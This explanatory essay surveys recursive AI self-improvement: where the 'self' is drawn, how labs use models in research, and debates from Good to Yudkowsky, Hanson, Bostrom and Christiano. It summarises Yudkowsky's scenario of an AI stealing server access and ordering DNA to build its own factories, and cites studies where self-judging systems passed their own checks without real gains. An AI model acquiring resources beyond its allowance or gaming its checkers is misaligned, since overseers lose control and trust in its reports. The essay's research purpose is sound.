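# What counts as the self in arguments about AI self-improvement

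## What does "self-improvement" mean when an AI helps to build the next AI?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves the means of making better AI, so that earlier gains help produce later ones. Interest in the idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would bring on an "intelligence explosion", in which machine ability would rapidly grow far beyond human ability. Researchers use the word "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. AI companies now discuss recursive self-improvement as current engineering, and they disagree about whether it has started. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it is about what "self" means.

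Suppose an AI company gives its current model the program that the company uses to train models and asks for a faster version. The model rewrites several parts, and an engineer reads the changes, checks the test results and approves them. Months later, the company uses the faster program to train a successor, meaning the next model, built partly or wholly with the current model's help. It trains the successor on chips bought with revenue from the current model. An AI clearly helped make the improvement, but whether it improved *itself* depends on the boundary, the line between what counts as part of the improving system and what counts as supplied from outside.

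Under the model boundary, the improving system is a single model, perhaps together with its scaffold (the program that gives it tools, memory and instructions). The engineer, the chips and the money are outside inputs, which the system uses but does not produce. On this reading, very little self-improvement took place, because the present model is as capable after the rewrite as it was before. The gain went to a different model, and only because a person approved the change and a company paid for the training.

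The lab boundary includes the whole company, with its people and computers. The engineer's approval becomes an internal step, and the company has plainly improved its own ability to build models. New chips made by another firm and money from customers still come from outside, although the company can get more of both when its models improve. Methods that its researchers learned from other people's papers also come from outside. The ecosystem boundary includes all organisations that contribute to AI progress, including the chipmaker, the rival labs and the universities. Electricity, raw materials and people who join the field from other work remain outside.

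The choice matters because the usual test of a runaway process is to hold outside inputs fixed and ask whether progress still speeds up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls such progress self-sustaining acceleration. Its simplest model holds human research labour fixed. Its fullest model lets AI earnings pay for more chips and data, and the paper notes that "output" in this model can stand for a country's GDP or a single AI firm's revenue. The chip purchase in the example above is therefore an outside input in one version of the model and part of the loop in another.

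Existing definitions use all three boundaries. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from more than two dozen publications. In 2007, Stephen Omohundro wrote of a system that understands its own behaviour and changes itself, which puts the boundary at the model. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky allowed for either one system or a collection of systems that together automate research. In 2026, Tom Davidson and co-authors described feedback across a network of research sectors, where a discovery in one speeds up discovery in others. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses "self" in "a purely structural way", meaning only that the process refers back to itself, and would accept "recursive auto-improvement" as a substitute.

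*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, without any single program rewriting itself. It concludes that anyone who calls the process autonomous should specify how much people still do and where. This is a good rule, because an AI system that needs no engineers may still need a chip factory.

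### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Work on it starts with ideas, such as a change to the model's design, a new source of training data, or a better way to reward good answers. Researchers test these in experiments, mostly on a small scale, where a failed idea wastes little computing power. The ideas that work go into the main training run, which uses a very large number of chips to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Teams then evaluate the model for ability and for dangerous behaviour, and the company decides whether to release it. Release brings in revenue and data from users. The company may also use a model in its own research before any release, which is called internal deployment, so the cycle can begin again before outsiders have seen the model.

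Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and experiments used the rest. So even if a company's AI proposes ideas faster, the company still needs chips to test them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same work as a chain in which a failure at any step can delay the whole. The company tracks where AI is used with a task list from the research group Epoch AI, which divides the research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, wrote mostly research and infrastructure code. By August their use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of their output.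 People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws the dividing line in much the same place. The company's model, Claude, can match or outperform skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified, but falls well short of them in choosing goals. One of Anthropic's routine tests resembles the opening example. Staff give each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI model and ask for the fastest version that still passes fixed correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the result as a real-world training speed-up, since it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

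Sometimes the helper and the successor are earlier and later versions of the same model. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it described the model as "instrumental in creating itself". Futurism's *Creation Myth* reported that this meant the team had used early versions to debug the model's training. People directed the work throughout. This case is closer to literal self-improvement than the opening example, but still some way from a machine redesigning itself.

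### What people mean by the term

In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, classified how people use the term "recursive self-improvement." All the writers they read agreed that it involves feedback in which a model's capabilities help to improve models. Some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Still others reserve the term for AI that builds its successor entirely on its own.

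The loosest usage has the advantage of describing something people can observe now, without forecasting where it leads, but it excludes little. Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity could be described as contributing to its own improvement, and they avoid giving "recursive self-improvement" a technical meaning.

METR cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as an example of the demanding usage. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert sets three conditions: the loop is closed, so that models keep producing better models; each round yields a bigger improvement than the last; and no friction builds up to slow progress. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects friction to break all three conditions, because automated research is too narrow, extra agents repeat one another's work, and people keep competing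 for computing power. This definition captures what makes the subject alarming, but nobody can confirm that it is met from a snapshot of how a lab works, because it concerns growth over several rounds.

Anthropic's report takes the autonomy view, defining recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". An observer could check this more directly, by looking at whether people still choose the goals and judge the results. Full autonomy is also the point at which human oversight would change most. However, this definition doesn't cover speed. Fortune (2026) uses a weaker condition, that models design and build the next generation "with little human intervention", but doesn't specify how little.

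In the newsletter *Import AI 460*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of that report, uses two definitions of recursive self-improvement. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, and Clark puts the chance of this by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. The "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI labs. Clark thinks this has started at Anthropic, but calls the evidence suggestive, not conclusive. Clark could therefore report in a single month, from largely the same data, that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and that it had probably begun. The two statements are compatible because Clark draws the boundary of the self differently in each. An AI system improves in the maximalist version, while the improvement in the prosaic version is, in Clark's words, "at the level of a lab".

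### Who does the work, what changes, and whether the loop lasts

The word "self" combines three questions that have separate answers. One is who does the work. Machines can take over the work gradually, and OpenAI's targets are two steps in that process. The company says it already has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its next target, planned for March 2028, is an automated researcher that Fortune describes as able to set its own research questions. Cunningham's survey also quotes a scale from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, based on what would happen if either the people or the AI were removed from a whole sector. At "adequacy", the AI could just barely keep up some output without people. At "parity", losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", productivity would rise if the people left.

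Types of self-improvement also differ in what they change. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that labels such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" cover fundamentally different ambitions. An AI may revise an answer it has just given, adapt its scaffold, produce training data, or carry out AI research. Only some of these changes reach the next model, and fewer still make it better at AI research. For example, a model that learns to write faster chip code does not necessarily get better at choosing experiments.

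*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold for self-sustaining improvement at a reproduction number of one, not at any particular level of intelligence. The reproduction number is how much further improvement one unit of improvement causes, after allowing for the rising difficulty of research. If it stays at one half, a first unit of improvement leads to half a unit, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches two units. If it stays at 1.1, each round adds more than the last.

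Full automation therefore does not imply acceleration. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, improved by playing against itself and training on the results, within a design that people had fixed beforehand. It reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without a human player or teacher. Genewein and colleagues nonetheless cite it as an example of how repeated self-training tends to level off as returns diminish. An AI lab that dismissed all its researchers at Cotra's point of adequacy would be fully automated but slower than before. Even much better AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic expects that once models build their successors alone, the pace will depend on computing power and any gains in how efficiently AI uses it.

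Acceleration does not require full automation. Suppose that people keep a tenth of the work in a research project and AI makes the other nine tenths nine times as fast. The project then takes a fifth of the time, although people still make every decision about direction. With that tenth unchanged, no AI could make the project more than ten times as fast. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, and Anthropic reports already meeting it, because human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude wrote more of the code. Below the limit, a better model can still speed up work on the next one. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that depends on how strongly research responds to AI capability, with no minimum share of the work for machines. They add that the condition can hold for a while and then fail, which would produce a growth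 spurt.

A large acceleration need not be an explosion in the strict sense either. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. Takeoff speed is defined separately. Under Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, also in Cunningham's survey, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This definition measures the whole economy, and AI could advance very quickly at AI research for some time without much effect on world output.

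AI progress could accelerate even if no AI did any research. In one of the loops that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better models bring in more money, which is spent on more training chips, which are used to train better models. If the chips count as part of the self, this is a feedback loop like any other; otherwise, it is a company spending more on an outside input. The loop could sustain an acceleration while human engineers wrote all the code, provided that earnings rose steeply enough with capability and capability rose steeply enough with the number of chips.

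## Who or what was supposed to improve itself in the earlier debates?

The first argument for an intelligence explosion, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), started from a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all their successors, so people would have to invent only the first. The argument did not involve companies, revenue or chip purchases.

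In Good's argument, a line of machines improves as each designs the next, and no machine has to alter itself. The argument assumes that a machine cleverer than any person can do the work of machine design. But Good compares the machine with one person at a time, and no single person, however clever, designs and builds a modern computer, which takes several industries. Good's conclusion follows quickly if one mind can do the work. Otherwise, the machine has to outperform those industries or get their cooperation, and being cleverer than any one person doesn't guarantee that it can do either.

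Good's guesses about the machine itself were partly right. He thought the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which describes today's models well. He also thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

### A program that rewrites itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated the self as a single program. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits him with the term "seed AI" and defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) assumed by default that one such program would become superintelligent and develop nanotechnology as fast as physical materials allow. After enough rewriting,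 hardly any of the original code would be left, so the "self" that persists would be at most a set of goals, which each version has to pass on intact.

In a 2008 blog post, later included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky explained why the rewriting matters. Natural selection produced brains, and brains produced science, but science has hardly changed the brain. Today's scientists think with the same brain structures as the first farmers. Progress has therefore come from a problem-solver that stays the same while its tools improve. In a seed AI, the problem-solver would improve too.

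A system that rewrites its own code won't necessarily keep improving. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can process its own source code. It might become 50 per cent faster, but only once, because the extra speed doesn't help it find further improvements. Yudkowsky's argument requires changes to the part of the system that makes the changes, and this requirement is clearest at the model boundary.

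A seed AI would still begin with outside inputs. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes a scenario in which the AI first rewrites its software and buys or steals access to more servers. It then works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Finally, it makes its own processors. The boundary of the self starts at the model and moves outward as the AI takes over its suppliers' work. Whether one system could outpace the rest of the world depends on how soon it could take over that work.

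### A firm whose tools improve its tools

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any small group could come to dominate most industries by improving its own tools. In the 2008 debate, he asked readers to imagine a start-up called UberTool. Tool companies use tools themselves, and sometimes tool A helps to improve tool B, which helps to improve C, which helps to improve A. When such a cycle is short and each tool greatly improves the next, the whole set can improve quickly. UberTool's founders have found a promising set. They plan to sell a few minor patents, keep the main improvements to themselves, and continue until their costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

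Douglas Engelbart made the closest real attempt that Hanson knew of. In 1962 he proposed computer tools that would help their makers build better tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of the century and understood much of what it would lead to. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and in the early 1970s the team lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of makers and users.

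In Hanson's view, a trading economy is the thing that improves. He thought futurists tend to imagine self-sufficient colonies, factories and minds because people have not accepted how much they depend on one another. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. If that holds for AI, a project that cuts itself off to protect its secrets gives up most of its progress.

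Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would fail, and gave a calculation to explain why. If a firm creates a share *s* of the progress it uses, and makes its own work more productive by a fraction *g*, its overall progress speeds up by about *s* × *g*. If *s* is 1 per cent, a 50 per cent improvement in the firm's own work speeds up its overall progress by only half a per cent. In addition, Engelbart's tools helped with typing and editing but left the hard creative work to an unchanged brain. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of writing consists of struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would be a real gain of 2 per cent.

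The two disagreed about whether an AI could raise *s*. Yudkowsky argued that if UberTool were itself a mind, it could automate more and more of the intellectual work that the outside world does for it. Hanson replied that automation need not bring production under one roof. Different groups could each automate one part of the work and go on trading. This seems to me the better-posed version of their dispute

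An observer can check this by seeing whether the leading developers rely less on outside ideas and suppliers as AI takes over more research.

### Local and global takeoff

Yudkowsky measured feedback with *k*, which in reactor physics is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron causes. *k* corresponds to the reproduction number, so gains amplify when it exceeds one. The first artificial reactor, at Chicago in 1942, ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

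Yudkowsky applied the distinction to AI. An AI that rewrites its software or moves onto existing servers gets returns quickly, while one that needs new chip factories gets them more slowly. Two loops can therefore have the same reproduction number but run at very different speeds.

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky then asks whether a takeoff would happen in one place or everywhere. He starts with the fact that China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3 per cent, although Australia was more developed. This is puzzling if knowledge brings increasing returns, because the country with the most knowledge should then pull further ahead. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders, so China could easily import what others had already worked out.

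Early humans and chimpanzees show the opposite pattern. Genetic improvements in the human line did not reach the chimpanzee gene pool, so chimpanzees fell further behind. Strong feedback produces a lone leader only if the gains stay inside the boundary. If the genes had spread between the species, humans would not have pulled far ahead, however strongly each brain improvement encouraged the next.

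From this, Yudkowsky sketched two extremes:

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different for projects to trade what their AIs have learned | Similar enough to trade knowledge, code and algorithms |
| Projects | Few, and mostly secretive | Very many; selling an innovation pays better than hiding it |
| Source of gains | A basic advance that no rival has | The world's AIs and published research, far more than any AI's changes to itself |
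| Large systems | Spread over more hardware and keep one set of goals | Split into parts with goals of their own |
| Leads | A late spike turns a seven-day lead into a gulf | Leads stay small, and laggards catch up cheaply |
| Outcome | One AI can restrain its competitors | Much trade and no global coordination |

Yudkowsky warned that these features do not have to occur together. A global takeoff might also leave people out, since a new algorithm is easy to install in a computer but very hard to install in a brain.

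Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he expected the returns on reinvested intelligence to be very large. In a deliberately absurd example from the paper, a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence within five seconds. The runner-up is very unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds, so the number of projects and their publishing habits hardly matter. A lesser reason was the variety of AI designs at the time, though Yudkowsky partly conceded this point to Hanson because open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing algorithms.

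Hanson found the case for such large returns thin. It required one AI to go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week, a gain Hanson put at more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that the early stages could take years. Hanson's deeper objection was that the model leaves out too many factors. Anyone can derive infinite growth by picking two things that speed each other up and ignoring everything else. In real economies, dozens of factors interact, many of them slow the others down, and the result is usually steady exponential growth. A narrow boundary makes it easy to forget the factors that slow growth. Yudkowsky could answer that economic history covers only periods in which the brain stayed fixed, so it can't show what happens when the problem-solver improves as well.

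### Bostrom's crossover point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute a formula in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Brundage (2015), in a review for the journal *Futures*, rated as markedly clearer and more rigorous than earlier work. The formula is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Suppose a system does all the work on itself, with effort in proportion to its intelligence. Its intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a rate equal to its square (in suitable units) and reaches infinity in finite time.

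Bostrom divided optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving a system, into contributions from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. At first the system contributes almost nothing. Crossover is the point at which it contributes more than the project and the world combined. Bostrom argued that beyond this point, making the system more capable greatly increases its optimisation power, and that explosive growth follows for a fairly wide range of recalcitrance curves, which describe how the difficulty of improving the system changes as it becomes more capable.

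The date of crossover, when a system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than outsiders do, depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Suppose a model supplies 30 units of the effort behind its successor, the company's staff 50, and the rest of the world 20. If the system is the model alone, crossover is still some way off, because the model supplies 30 units and outsiders supply 70. If the system is the whole lab, it supplies 80 units and has already crossed over. It could have done so before any AI did research, if the staff alone contributed more than the outside world. If the system is the entire ecosystem, almost all the effort is internal from the start, so there is no later date at which crossover occurs.

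The research is the same in all these cases, but Bostrom's reason for caring about crossover applies only in the first, because a better model does more work on the next one. A company's engineers do not become cleverer each time the model does, so a company can supply most of the effort for decades without any acceleration. It is more useful to measure how much total effort rises when the model improves, which can be a lot even while the model's share is below half. Progress also doesn't have to change suddenly at crossover. If outside effort and recalcitrance stay constant, progress at that moment is twice as fast as the outsiders could have made it alone.

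### Civilisation, services and the world economy

In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, rejected the idea that the self is the model alone. Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that a gifted person who grew up without them would achieve little. No individual has designed an intelligence greater than their own, and in Chollet's view, if anything does, it will be civilisation, through the work of countless people. Civilisation already improves itself, since science produces tools that help science. But Chollet claimed that its progress has been roughly linear, even though the resources going into it have grown exponentially, because problems get harder and larger groups spend more time coordinating.

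Yudkowsky had already published the best reply to Chollet. The gains from farming, science and computers all came without any way to enlarge brains, speed up neurons or improve the brain's algorithms, so the record of civilisation shows what reinvestment achieves when the brain stays constant. Yudkowsky thought that if it did stay constant, the twenty-first century might bring as much technological change as the twentieth, which is not far from Chollet's view. Chollet's essay is strong evidence against an AI that becomes brilliant in isolation, but weaker evidence against one that has read civilisation's books, uses its tools and exists in a million copies.

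The engineer Eric Drexler accepted that AI research might speed up dramatically, but he rejected the assumption in the seed AI story that this requires a single agent with plans of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler divided AI research into tasks such as proposing designs, preparing data, running training and testing results. Separate AI services could perform each task, and better services would help developers produce better services. The unit that improves is the whole research process. No component needs to want to improve itself or have any long-term goal, and people can still decide what to build.

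The writer Gwern Branwen had made the main counter-argument in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that a system that chooses its own actions can also choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think, so it should outperform a passive tool even at tasks that look passive. Competition would then push developers towards agents. This gives a reason to doubt that developers would stop at services if faster agents were available, though it doesn't show that services can't accelerate research.

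Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, instead measured takeoff by the output of the whole world economy. Under his 2018 definition, even a slow takeoff includes a four-year doubling of world output, or growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent in recent decades. He argued for slow takeoff on the grounds that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it, and that many firms will already be using the mediocre ones to make money. The first excellent system would then enter an economy that is already growing fast, with competitors close behind.

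Christiano also answered the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not selecting them for science or technology, so a small change in what it selected for could produce a sudden jump in those abilities. AI developers select for useful abilities all along, which leaves fewer large gains for a single discovery to produce.

In published conversations with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky objected to using economic output to measure takeoff speed. Regulation and slow-moving industries might keep AI out of much of the economy until very late, so AI could become extremely capable before output doubled in four years. Christiano's definition would classify that as a fast takeoff even if AI research itself had sped up gradually over many years. The definition is more useful for judging how much economic warning the world will get than for judging whether progress in AI research speeds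 up further progress.

### Which predictions have held up

Hanson was right that AI projects could share what they had made. In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody could buy ready-made cognitive content and plug it into a new AI, and he thought a wide trade in AI knowledge and skills was very unlikely. Developers now routinely download the weights of a trained model and adapt them. Most leading language models also descend from one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Hanson had expected designs to converge, because new technologies tend to appear in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a few. But two of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local takeoff are now closer to being met. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they publish much less than they used to. For example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not even give the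 model's size.

Both men misjudged how developers would build general AI. Hanson said an AI would have to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated knowledge, and language models do so by training on human writing. But he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, and dismissed the idea of feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture as "pure fantasy". Training on a large part of the internet is much closer to that idea than to Cyc. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly architecture and architecture was mostly deep insight. But the large gains of recent years owe much to training similar networks on more data with more chips, and the people who train them still can't fully explain how they work.

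Yudkowsky did better on generality. In 2008 he doubted that anyone could build an AI to replace a person in one demanding job without also making it able to learn many others. Large models do write code, translate, and answer medical questions with the same weights. Hanson suggested that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Hanson also expected emulations of scanned human brains to arrive before other human-level AI, but these have not arrived. Drexler's record is also mixed. Companies are automating AI research task by task, as he described, but they mostly use general-purpose agents.

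The seed AI has not yet appeared. In 2008, Yudkowsky listed things that should not happen, including programmers, rather than the AI itself, smoothly improving an AI to human level and then somewhat beyond. Progress in the large-model era has looked more like that than like a program rewriting itself. In Anthropic's test, a model already far outdoes skilled people at speeding up training code, but people still choose the research goals. Christiano's expectation that mediocre self-improvers would come before excellent ones fits this record best. The record counts against Yudkowsky's prediction but does not yet refute it, because he expected the steepest progress to begin only when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers.

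Protein folding is a small test of how large a lead one project can gain and how long it lasts. Yudkowsky treated solving it as a sign that an AI was well into its takeoff. In the global scenario, by contrast, nobody would solve 90 per cent of the problem before someone else had solved 88 per cent. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures far more accurately than any competitor, so the jump was local. But AlphaFold 2 was a specialised program built by human researchers, and no takeoff accompanied it. By the following summer, less than a year later, an academic group had come close to its accuracy, partly by building on what DeepMind had disclosed.

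Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff mainly because he thought reinvested intelligence would bring very large returns. His lesser reason, the variety of AI designs, has largely disappeared. The central question, whether returns are very large or diminish as Chollet claimed, remains open. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. With an outside input growing that fast, steady progress is compatible with strong, weak or almost no feedback.

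## What does a single AI system change when it improves itself?

Many programs now rewrite parts of their own code, as Yudkowsky's seed AI would, but most change only one part of themselves. If we count a single model and its scaffold as the self, the system might change its answers, its weights, its scaffold, the training code for a successor, or the test used to decide whether a change is an improvement.

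### Answers, weights and scaffolds

In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu classify self-improving systems by what they improve and who checks the result. A system may improve its behaviour in use, its weights, its evaluator (whatever decides which version is better), or the research process itself. A person may review every change, an automatic signal may check the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment, or the system may check and apply its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers belong to the second of these three groups.

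The smallest thing a system can change is its answer to the current task. A model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, but nothing carries over to the next task, and the revision often does not improve the answer. In one experiment from the survey, models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information fell by 55 per cent over the rounds, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single verification step in the third round restored progress.

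A change to a model's weights lasts. In the basic method, a model writes many solutions to a set of problems, a checker discards those with wrong answers, and further training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that remain. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two methods from 2025, do not need problems written by people, because the model sets the problems as well as solving them and learns from the results in both roles.

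This is self-improvement in a fairly literal sense, but a model can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving. The survey describes training pipelines in which the model kept what it learned from each round, but the pipeline didn't build up any knowledge of how to run the next one. The researchers who diagnosed this problem called it "scientific amnesia".

Changes to the scaffold also last, and people can read them, since they consist of code and written instructions. But models are not necessarily good at making them. On SkillsBench, a benchmark for reusable written procedures, the ones people wrote raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while the ones language models wrote brought no measurable gain.

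### Why improvement needs a checker

Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that guide self-improvement by reliability. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, come first because they do not accept a false proof. Tests that run code come second, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Learned judges, usually language models that grade other models' work, come third. A model's confidence in its own answer comes last. In the work surveyed, self-improvement is strongest where the signal is most reliable. The survey presents this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and it may partly reflect which experiments are cheap to run and easy to publish.

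*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives two examples of the effects of a weak signal. In a self-play study, a model judging its own work accepted more and more of its answers, while its accuracy on a hidden test did not change. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task it was supposed to learn.

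*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes the pattern as a law. It holds that self-improvement is possible only in domains where results can be checked, and that capability determines only whether it would be worthwhile there. The paper also recommends reporting two numbers for every result, one for what the system amplified and one for what it imported. The second number matters for where we draw the system's boundary, because a benchmark or proof checker that people built is an outside input even if nobody intervenes once the program starts.

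### From proofs to tests

The most demanding checker is theoretical. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The program starts with two parts. One acts in the world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function might be the expected total reward from now until the machine stops running. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

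Under this rule, a rewrite must be provably better than waiting. A machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching, so the value of waiting already includes any better rewrites it might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources. But the machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory.

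For language models, useful proofs are out of reach for a more practical reason. An extra tool might help one model and confuse another, depending on how each was trained, and nobody can derive the effect from axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with experiment. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model whose scaffold lets it run commands and edit files, and repeats four steps:

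1. A selection rule picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of coding tasks and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then more if it can still edit code. Any agent that keeps this ability joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

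The main run went through 80 rounds in about two weeks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks and the best later agent solved 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were sensible engineering. For example, later agents could view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, or attempt a problem several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

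Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions. In one, the first agent wrote all the changes, even after the system had produced better agents, and the early gains tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, and one bad change made later progress harder. The archive helped because the line leading to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

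The language model stayed fixed throughout, and the agents could not edit the archive or the selection rule. The improved scaffold also worked with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than the model used in the run, solved 19 per cent of 200 SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the improved one. The system produced the improved scaffold, but it could not have produced the newer model, which Anthropic made.

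### Does a better agent make a better improver?

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. Later systems treat the two abilities separately. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the quality of its descendants, and Hyperagents makes the part that proposes changes editable too.

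Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested the assumption directly. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the scaffold of an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to a target score. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites without human help and kept seven. On four benchmarks not used to choose the rewrites, the final agent matched or beat one that engineers at Weco AI, the researchers' company, had developed over two years. One of the four involved weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks.

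The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Even if no rewrite made any difference and scores varied only by chance, a system that kept every rewrite that beat the best score so far could still accept some. The first rewrite would have a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the second a one-in-three chance, and so on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a system trying 99 useless rewrites would keep an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100, or about 4.2 rewrites. This assumes independent errors, so it is only a rough guide, but two further AIDE² runs kept just two and four rewrites. The separate benchmarks are much better evidence, because a lucky score on the selection tasks would not raise scores on them.

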